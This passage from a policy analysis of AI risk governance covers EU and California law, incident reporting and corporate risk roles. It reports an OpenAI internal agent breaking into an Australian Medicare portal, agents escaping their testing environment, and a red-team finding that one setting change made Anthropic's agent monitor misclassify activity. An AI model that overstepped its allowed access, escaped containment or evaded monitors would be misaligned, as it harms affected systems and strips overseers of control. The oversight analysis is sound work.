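A spam filter should not have to go through the same checks as a system that decides who gets a loan. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's risk tiers as an attempt to combine precaution against serious harm with proportionality, so that harmless uses avoid most of the regulatory burden. Anyone who rejects tiers needs another way to avoid regulating every use equally, and most alternatives would also require judging which uses are more dangerous.

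Fixed categories are also predictable. The vendor of a hiring tool can look up the tool's category before spending money on development, and a rejected applicant can find out which rules applied. If regulators judged each system individually, as Ebers would prefer, the classification would fit the risk better, but small companies might need a lawyer to learn which rules they faced. The Act's exemption for systems without significant risk is a compromise between fixed categories and individual judgement. The EU made its rules somewhat less predictable by changing the dates six days before a deadline.

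The best argument for risk-based regulation may be that regulators have limited staff. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems and an agency that can inspect 100 a year. If the agency chose at random, it would reach each system about once a century. If the law identifies 500 as high-risk and the agency inspects only those, it can reach each one every five years. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of inspectors.

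These arguments support having tiers, provided that somebody regularly checks whether harm is occurring in the lower ones. A regulator that looked only at high-risk systems would never find out that it had misclassified companion chatbots. None of the arguments shows that the EU has drawn its categories in the right places.

### California's different approach

California regulates frontier AI without sorting uses into tiers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

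Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of serious dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

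SB 53 is much narrower than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. Neither the hypothetical hacking model, which adds ten ransomware attacks costing $5 million each, nor the hiring tool would qualify. California leaves the hiring tool to other laws, including rules against employment discrimination that it updated in 2025 to cover automated decisions.

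The two laws also differ in who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can dispute whether they have done enough. SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk for developers. It mainly makes the developer's own promises public and binding, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

This has the advantage of simplicity. California didn't have to wait for technical standards, and a prosecutor can compare what a company did with what it had published. But a developer can lower its legal risk by promising less. The state has much less to enforce against a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" than against one that commits to halting development at a certain threshold, as OpenAI did in its 2025 framework. SB 53 would work better if the state also set minimum content for the thresholds. The law does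 at least provide for revision, since from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update its definitions.

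## Monitoring, reporting incidents and revising decisions

Laws and safeguards for AI are based on estimates that may be wrong, so somebody has to check what happens after a decision and, as in IRGC's framework, use the results to correct the original assessment.

Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool retrains it to stop penalising career gaps. The employer then has recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications each month. The recruiters still find many well-qualified parents and tell the vendor, who discovers that the tool now marks people down for having switched to part-time work. The vendor can retrain the tool again, but it should also revise its assessment, in which it assumed that career gaps were the whole problem. Otherwise it will keep giving other customers the same wrong estimate.

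IRGC lists several deficits at this stage. People may ignore a decision or carry it out badly, the results may not be evaluated, or officials may refuse to reconsider the decision when new knowledge arrives. Poor implementation is fairly easy to spot because an outsider can compare the rule with what a company does. It is harder to notice that feedback is missing, since an organisation can collect incident reports for years without changing anything.

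### Fixing a fault and learning from it

Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, distinguishes reacting to a disaster from planning to keep learning. After the floods of 1953, the Dutch government repaired its dikes and set up a continuing review of them. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA repaired the seal that had failed, but in 1989 it chose fixed safety tests over the continuing programme of experiments that the US National Academy of Sciences had recommended. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 to a different fault. Repairing the seal could not have revealed that fault. The experiments might have, though nobody can show that they would have.

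The number of faults people find depends on how hard they look. Oye notes that the United States tested 0.05% of its cattle for BSE and found two cases, while Japan tested all of its cattle and found twenty. The American count is therefore weak evidence of how common the disease was. Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than a careless one and may appear more dangerous.

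It also matters who investigates. Since a 1975 reform, the United States has kept the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents and near misses, separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. An agency that had certified a faulty aircraft would have a motive to blame the pilot. The board only makes recommendations, but Oye notes that the regulator, manufacturers and airlines usually act on them.

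### Planned adaptive regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, when a regulator first writes a rule, it also decides how it will learn from experience and update the rule. The three parts of IRGC's definition are a schedule for review and revision, monitoring of how well the rule works, and funding for research on the questions the review will have to answer.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, consider the American air-quality standards probably the most fully developed example of planned adaptation. The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for six major pollutants every five years. EPA's research staff summarise the health evidence, and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider changing a limit. EPA also monitors the air to find places that exceed the limits. Congress provided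 much more money for research on particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, than EPA had requested. The money paid for a ten-year programme designed to inform the coming reviews.

The research changed what EPA regulated as well as how much of it EPA allowed. Early policy concentrated on visible black smoke, and without the research, officials might have gone on arguing about how much smoke to allow. Studies then linked smaller particles most strongly to illness, so EPA switched to regulating particles under 10 micrometres across. It added the first limits for particles under 2.5 micrometres in 1997 and revised the annual limit in 2012 (EPA, 2016).

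EPA has missed the system's five-year deadlines, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Such systems are rare. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules and found only five that both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider a policy. Some of the others changed rules without first gathering new evidence, and some gathered evidence but made no changes. The highway safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

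The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules looks like change without learning, since no new evidence about harm prompted it. Planned adaptation combines scheduled reviews with research timed to inform them. California is due to review its definitions every year from 2027, but neither its law nor the EU's sets up such research. A regulator could, for example, commission studies of how much AI models help attackers, the least certain input in the ransomware estimate, and have the results ready before it reviews its thresholds.

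A five-year cycle would be too slow for AI. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public bodies review their arrangements every three or six months, covering incidents, near misses and model updates. Xavier has not tested this proposal. A ministry could probably keep to this schedule for its own AI systems, but a legislature couldn't rewrite a law that often. It could, however, let a regulator update the technical details.

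### What AI developers must report

Regulators can learn from incidents inside companies only if they hear about them. The table gives the main reporting duties in the EU and California.

| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay. Under the code of practice: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
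| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (once their rules apply) | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

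A company rarely knows the cause of an incident within a few days. The EU's code therefore calls for a short initial report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It mostly requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state keeps individual reports confidential but must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

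The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that rarely checks its records can comply and still report a failure months after it happened.

### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 shows where such delays arise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

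OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, about three months after the breach.

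A deadline of 15 days from discovery would have required OpenAI to send its email two weeks earlier, and a five-day deadline more than three weeks earlier. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, which were the longest part of the delay. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company began this review because of the Hugging Face incident in July. To catch such failures sooner, a developer would have to monitor its agents while they work, as OpenAI began doing more widely in August.

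OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU code's short initial report addresses this problem. However, neither law is likely to have covered the breach. Nobody died or was hurt, so California's definition probably didn't apply. The EU's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but the victim was outside the EU and the agent was still in internal use.

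A legal duty to report incidents achieves little if nobody enforces it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit that found Services Australia, a government agency, had itself been slow to report data breaches to the privacy regulator. Of the 165 breaches it reported over seven financial years, it reported 117 at least 50 days after becoming aware of them.

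Australia started revising its arrangements. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that it ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. It also commissioned a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

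These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations call for officials to consider a reporting duty but set no rule or start date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so Australia had a chance to learn from it without serious harm. But the government has not released the full review, which Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security, so outsiders can't check whether the 18 recommendations address the causes that the review found.

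OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October, one of its executives told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI has also begun to publish accounts of incidents, and by 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

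The list is useful to other developers, who can look for similar failures in their own records, but it is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. The concentration in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many its searches missed.

### Waymo's freeway ban

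On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's statement that no collisions or injuries resulted. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

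| Step | Medicare breach | Waymo on freeways |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | OpenAI found it in its own records about eight weeks later | The cars were on public roads, and in one case highway patrol officers were there |
| Preventing a repeat | OpenAI chose its own new safeguards, and the government secured its systems | The state barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |
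| Judging how common the problem is | 19 published cases, with no reliable rate | A record of more than 270 million driverless miles |
| Revising the rules | Australia plans a regulator and new legislation | The state can lift, keep or widen the restriction under existing rules |

California's main advantage was a licence that it could narrow. This let it act before anyone was hurt, without shutting the service down. A week after the ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Australia had no comparable licence that it could narrow, so its government had to start by planning new laws.

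The mileage also helped people judge the incidents in proportion. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but California requires companies to report collisions, and police or other drivers can contradict a false report.

Even 270 million miles is too few for a firm comparison of fatal crashes, because American drivers are involved in roughly one per 100 million miles, which would mean only about three over that distance. A good average also doesn't show that the cars can handle a construction closure, so California could accept the 82% figure and still have good reason to impose the ban. This was Waymo's second pause in freeway rides in 2026, so even with data and a licence they can restrict, regulators may not prevent further trouble.

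The comparison with cars has several limits. A mile is a reasonable unit for a car's exposure to danger, but AI agents have no equivalent. A billion short test runs without internet access may be poor evidence about one long task with it. Cars are also visible to people nearby, whereas an agent's actions may leave traces only in private computer records. California controls its own roads, but OpenAI's agent affected government systems in another country.

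The cases also differ in the timing of permission. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers under a licence, while OpenAI's agent was still in internal training and evaluation. A licence required only before a model's release would have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach. To work like California's, a licence would have to cover what agents may do during training, including which outside systems they can reach.

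### Revision against stability

Companies find it hard to plan when rules change often. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, notes that stable rules encourage investment and that firms fear revisions will only make rules stricter. Established firms may also prefer existing rules because they have succeeded under them. Regulators also have reason to resist revision, because it can weaken the justification for a rule that was hard to get adopted.

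Leaving a rule unchanged can also cause problems. Regulators required manufacturers to add extra metal to cast parts because casting was poorly understood. Engineers now understand it well, but the requirement remains. The rules on trans fats, in contrast, stayed too lenient. The US Food and Drug Administration classed trans fats as safe in the 1970s and moved against them only between 2003 and 2013, although a large study had linked them to heart disease in 1993. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year.

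Reopening a rule gives its opponents another chance to weaken it. In 2015, after reviewing its ozone standard, the EPA lowered the limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion. Members of Congress introduced at least 13 bills to block or delay the change or alter the agency's powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Issues in the 114th Congress* (2016). Sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless legislators renew it, are riskier. They are a good way to remove outdated burdens, but they also let opponents end a useful safeguard just by preventing a vote.

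Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, support frequent revision but warn that it can lead to shallow analysis, weak oversight, uncertainty for businesses and too much industry influence. They suggest regular review periods, published timetables and transition periods in which both old and new rules are valid. These measures would make revisions more predictable but would do less to limit industry influence, because the unequal resources that Amodio sees in standards bodies would remain.

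The air-quality system offers a partial remedy, since outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide what to do. Its reviews have led officials to tighten some limits and relax others, which should reassure companies that revision doesn't always mean stricter rules. AI regulators could also review thresholds on fixed dates and keep unscheduled changes for urgent problems, as California did with freeways. Regulators should have to publish their evidence whether they tighten a rule or relax it.

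Legislators can also plan for delays. If the AI Act had been written from the start so that its high-risk rules applied a fixed time after the technical standards were ready, companies could have planned for the delay. But companies that help write the standards could then have gained time by working slowly, so the Act would also have needed a final date by which the rules applied regardless.

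## Assigning responsibility inside AI companies

After documenting the Medicare breach, OpenAI took about four weeks to warn the Australian agency. A company is more likely to send such a warning quickly if one named person has to send it and somebody else checks. Companies in older industries therefore divide responsibility for a risk among several roles.

A risk owner is a senior manager who is responsible for one risk, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks. Advisers help the owner and challenge the owner's judgement. Senior management makes the largest decisions, including whether to release a product. Internal auditors check whether these arrangements work, and the board supervises senior management. Companies separate these roles for much the same reason that IRGC separates assessors from decision-makers.

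### The three lines of defence

The best-known way of arranging these roles is the "three lines of defence" model. Its origins are unclear, but it probably dates from the late 1990s or early 2000s, and it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–8. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) works out how AI companies could use it.

The managers who develop and sell the product form the first line, because they are closest to its risks. At a research lab, this responsibility starts with the senior researcher in charge of a project and ends with an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting the responsibility between two executives, since this can dilute it.

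The second line supports those managers and questions their work. It usually includes a risk management team under a chief risk officer and lawyers who advise on compliance. Lawyers who can decide whether a product complies belong to the first line instead. Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to existing safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see risk management as their job. This advice seems doubtful for a frontier developer, where safety researchers may be the only people outside the product team who can tell whether a test result is misleading.

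The third line is internal audit, a permanent unit that is independent of management and reports to the board. Its auditors can interview researchers, attend development meetings or hire a team to attack a model. Boards need internal audit because outside directors work part-time and otherwise depend on executives for information. External auditors can't fully replace an internal unit, since they may lack context and the company may not want to show them its unreleased research.

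In 2023, Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or AI labs had adopted the model. The large companies had internal audit teams, but these often neglected harm to society. The labs usually had no such team.

Schuett expects three main benefits. The model could expose gaps, as when two teams each assume the other is handling a risk. It could reveal safeguards that seem sound as written but don't work in practice, and it could give the board information that hasn't passed through management. Schuett admits that these arguments are mostly theoretical. No public data show how often gaps in responsibility cause AI incidents, and the model won't help if staff are unable or unwilling to find problems. In other industries, internal auditors also have a reputation for stepping in too late and siding with management.

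### Six components of governance

Campos and colleagues divide governance inside an AI company into six components: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit, and transparency. Four of these correspond closely to the roles already described. Campos and colleagues say the chief risk officer should be accountable for the process of managing risk but should not own any risk, because an officer who did would have to challenge their own decisions.

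Campos and colleagues include culture because people several levels below senior management create risks and are often the first to notice them. Each manager in between has an incentive to pass on good news. If bad news goes through four managers, and each passes on 70% of it, senior management hears only 24%. Campos and colleagues therefore want anonymous reporting and a "just culture", an aviation term for a culture in which people can report problems without retaliation.

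Transparency means telling outsiders which risks the company's products pose to society, who makes decisions about those risks, and what incidents have happened. It lets outsiders check the other five components.

### Following one release decision

Suppose a developer requires stronger security for any model that scores at least 60% on a set of hacking exercises. The security would take two months to install. A new model scores 58% on the usual test, but 63% when testers allow it more attempts. The product team wants to release it next week.

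The owner of the cyberattack risk records both scores in the risk register, a central list of the company's risks. Campos and colleagues suggest that each entry list the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and a plan with deadlines. The owner recommends relying on the 58%. The chief risk officer objects in writing that attackers can also make many attempts.

The chief executive now has to decide. Unless the company agreed beforehand which score counts, the chief executive can choose the one that keeps the launch on schedule.

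Neither Schuett nor Campos and colleagues specify who should sign what, but a company could apply their schemes as follows.

| Role | What it signs | Can it stop the release? | Sign in the records that the role is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | The register entry, including the residual risk | Yes, by refusing to sign, unless senior management overrules the refusal | The entry names a whole team or nobody, and deadlines pass without explanation |
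| Chief risk officer | A written opinion, including any objections | No, but the officer can take an objection to the board | There is no opinion, or its date is later than the decision |
| Chief executive or senior risk committee | The decision and the reasons for it | Yes | The model is in use, but nobody can find a dated decision |
| Internal audit | A report to the board on whether the process works | No | Several incidents have the same cause, and no audit report mentions it |
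| Board | The company's risk limit and any exception to it | Yes, and it can replace the chief executive | The minutes mention the release only afterwards, or discuss only revenue |

The chief risk officer has less power without a veto, but an officer with one would share responsibility for the release decision, and the company would then need someone else to challenge it. A reasonable compromise is to make the chief executive answer each of the officer's objections in writing and to send the objections and answers to the board before the release.

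A role that exists only on paper is harder to spot. Warning signs include a chief risk officer's opinion that repeats the risk owner's text, or five signatures collected in a single afternoon. The officer may have supported every release for two years because the models were all safe enough, so an auditor should also check whether any objection led to a better safeguard or another test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

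Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group advises, the chief executive decides and the board can step in. This matches the middle of the scheme fairly well, but the advisers and the chief executive all work for the company that profits from a release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, relies heavily on published reasoning. Anthropic promises Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It publishes them with some sensitive details removed and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

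Anthropic previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of development. Anthropic also publishes safety goals that it calls ambitious but not "hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress. This makes an internal auditor's job harder, because an auditor can report a broken commitment as a breach but a missed goal only as slow progress.

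According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic must seek approval from above senior management if the case for proceeding depends partly on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, must both approve. The extra approval makes sense because almost any developer can argue that a competitor's model is nearly as dangerous.

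For AI that could replace a company's entire research staff, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on using its models. The usual division of roles offers little protection against an executive who breaks these rules, because a board can't reverse a decision that the executive carries out secretly with an unrestricted model.

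These documents describe who decides, but they give outsiders little idea of how often advisers object or what happens when they do.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

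OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons.

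The three researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had explained verbally, but not in writing, that the reason for the firing was how Korbak communicated with METR. Korbak responded, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it. By their account, Balesni coordinated his work with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had received access to an executive's email for recruiting and later asked the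 IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about a kind of model that is harder to monitor.

The two accounts may partly describe the same conduct. Someone can share information with an evaluator in good faith and still break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people who cause it trouble. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need to see the rules in force at the time, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did something similar. OpenAI has published none of this for the three cases, so the dismissals show neither that it punished internal challenge nor that challenge is safe there.

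The dismissals could still discourage other employees, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. A researcher who doesn't know what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak and colleagues say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but they are not neutral. They also mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development, so many employees had been willing to take a public position before the dismissals. An anonymous staff survey, run by someone who reports to the board, could show whether that willingness has changed. Counting the concerns that staff raise would be less useful, because a drop could mean either that there are fewer problems or that staff are more afraid to report them.

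Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would be useful even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because a company has good reasons to protect security details and private emails, and employees can follow written rules more easily. Internal auditors could also review any future dismissal of a safety employee and report to the board before it takes effect.

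### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

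Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and inform directors and senior officers at least quarterly. If an employee proves in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule matters because a company can nearly always find another fault in an employee's record.

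The protection is narrow, however. Much of what Korbak and Balesni describe is ordinary cooperation with outsiders, and a private evaluator such as METR is not on the list of protected recipients. The law might therefore not have protected those conversations even if the researchers' account is accurate. It also does little for an engineer worried about a hiring tool, since unfair rejections are not a catastrophic risk. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, which include a wider range of harms.

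Anonymity also has limits, because if only three people have seen a test result, their manager can easily guess who reported it. Whistleblowing is therefore best treated as a backup for when ordinary challenge fails. A company whose employees often need it probably has a problem with its risk owners or advisers.

### Do these structures change decisions?

Critics say the three lines model is bureaucratic and expensive and gives a false sense of security. In a 2021 survey of chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said their institutions had adopted the model. Yet Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk, in banking or elsewhere.

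Some evidence suggests that internal audit helps. A survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared business units within the same company and found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is weak evidence, because an audit can reassure managers without making anything safer. Other studies found that internal audit helps prevent and detect fraud. That is more convincing, but auditors have much more experience recognizing fraud than recognizing dangerous AI models.

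The financial crisis is a poor test of the three lines model, even though failures of risk management helped cause it, because many risk managers heard of the model only afterwards. A 2015 analysis by Arndorfer and Minto, which Schuett summarises, is more useful because it explains how the model has failed in financial institutions. Staff who took risks had incentives to put profit first. Risk teams were too close to those staff and often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and the quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors. AI companies could easily have the same problems, particularly if researchers own shares whose value depends on the next release.

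Another criticism from banking is that risk teams may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Suppose product managers, the risk team and internal audit each miss 20% of serious faults. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.8% of these faults. But if half of the faults that the product managers miss never appear in the documents they pass on, and the other two teams see only those documents, the figure rises to 10.4%. The risk team and internal audit would then catch fewer than half of the faults that the product managers missed.

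How well formal roles work also depends on how people behave in them. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), an interview study of AI risk management in British finance, cites research by Sheedy and Griffin concluding that risk structures are not enough without a prudent risk culture.

OpenAI's recent history offers mixed evidence on whether written rules control what people in a company do. California sued the company in November 2026 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The state has not yet proved these allegations, but if a court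 agrees with them, this will be a clear case of written rules failing to control what people did. On the other hand, OpenAI's rating of Astra did contribute to delays in August.

The critics are right that a company can have all the risk governance roles and still make the same decisions it would have made without them, but this is not inevitable. The failures in banking suggest some fairly simple improvements. AI companies could give risk teams and auditors direct access to test logs instead of summaries, and stop tying risk owners' bonuses to launch dates.

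## Overseeing AI companies from outside and holding them to account

Risk owners, chief risk officers and internal auditors all work for the company they are supposed to restrain, so someone outside it must also be able to question its decisions. People usually call this accountability, but the word has two uses. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, where an organisation behaves well, from accountability as a mechanism, where someone else can make it answer for what it does. An AI company may have the virtue without the mechanism, but the public then depends on its goodwill.

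### What it takes to hold someone to account

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Anyone describing such an arrangement should therefore be able to say who answers to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences.

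The consequences may be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many ombudsmen can't punish an agency, but they can report to a parliament that can. Bovens requires only that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

By this definition, publishing a safety report provides transparency but not accountability, because no specific person or body has to read it or respond. Consulting people before a decision is participation. Responsibility is a duty to carry out a task, such as testing a model, and liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Oversight is the power and means to check what a company does and correct it. An overseer can order a company to stop without hearing its reasons, while a court may demand an explanation years after anyone could have prevented the harm.

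### Who does each task, and who checks it

The table applies these distinctions to frontier AI under the rules of the EU, California and Illinois.

| Task | Who does it | Who outside checks it | Who can impose a legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the risk | Developers; lawmakers name some dangers | The EU's AI Office, mainly for the dangers in the code of practice | The European Commission, for systemic risks; **empty** for many other harms |
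| Estimating harm and likelihood | Developers | Government institutes and evaluators, mostly by invitation; the AI Office | The Commission |
| Finding out people's concerns | **Empty**: pollsters ask, but no developer has to | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Judging whether the risk is acceptable | Developers' executives and boards | The AI Office; METR, for some of Anthropic's reports | The Commission; **empty** in California, which sets no limit |
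| Choosing and carrying out safeguards | Developers | Evaluators, by invitation; in Illinois, a yearly auditor | The Commission; California, if a developer breaks its own framework |
| Monitoring and reporting incidents | Developers | Evaluators inside a few companies, on a small scale | The Commission and California, for incidents their rules cover |
| Revising the decision | Developers | The AI Office; in California, anyone who reads the published reasons | The Commission; **empty** in California once the developer has published the change |

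Developers do the work in six of the table's seven rows, so they both assess the risk and decide what to do about it, which IRGC advises against.

A small trial in March 2026 supports IRGC's view that separate assessors are more objective. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one employee of the evaluator METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to look at it.

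METR also said that this flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A public laboratory that received only a copy of the model would probably have missed it. Assessors can therefore be too physically separate from the people they assess. For IRGC's purpose, it matters more who employs the assessors and who can send them away.

The table is less encouraging about accountability. Many of the checks in the third column exist because a developer agreed to them, and the developer often decides what the assessor may see. Adding a second assessor whom the developer could neither choose nor dismiss would achieve most of what IRGC wants. Giving all assessment to a public body would be unrealistic, since developers have to test their models throughout training.

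### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute gets better access than most outsiders and doesn't need developers' money. It tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with the cyber safeguards switched off. But the British government set it up as a research body, not a regulator, so it has relied on developers' cooperation and has had no power of its own to stop a release. Its American counterpart also began by testing models under voluntary agreements.

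The results of the institute's December tests matched OpenAI's own rating of Astra, so they are little evidence of what would happen if, a week before a model's launch, the institute found it much more dangerous than its developer did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most private evaluators test a model remotely before its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the minimum under the EU's code as 20 business days of "black-box" access, in which evaluators can send prompts and read the answers but can't look inside the model. It concludes that such access supports only basic assurance. Remote tests also reveal little about how a company uses and supervises its own agents, such as those that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

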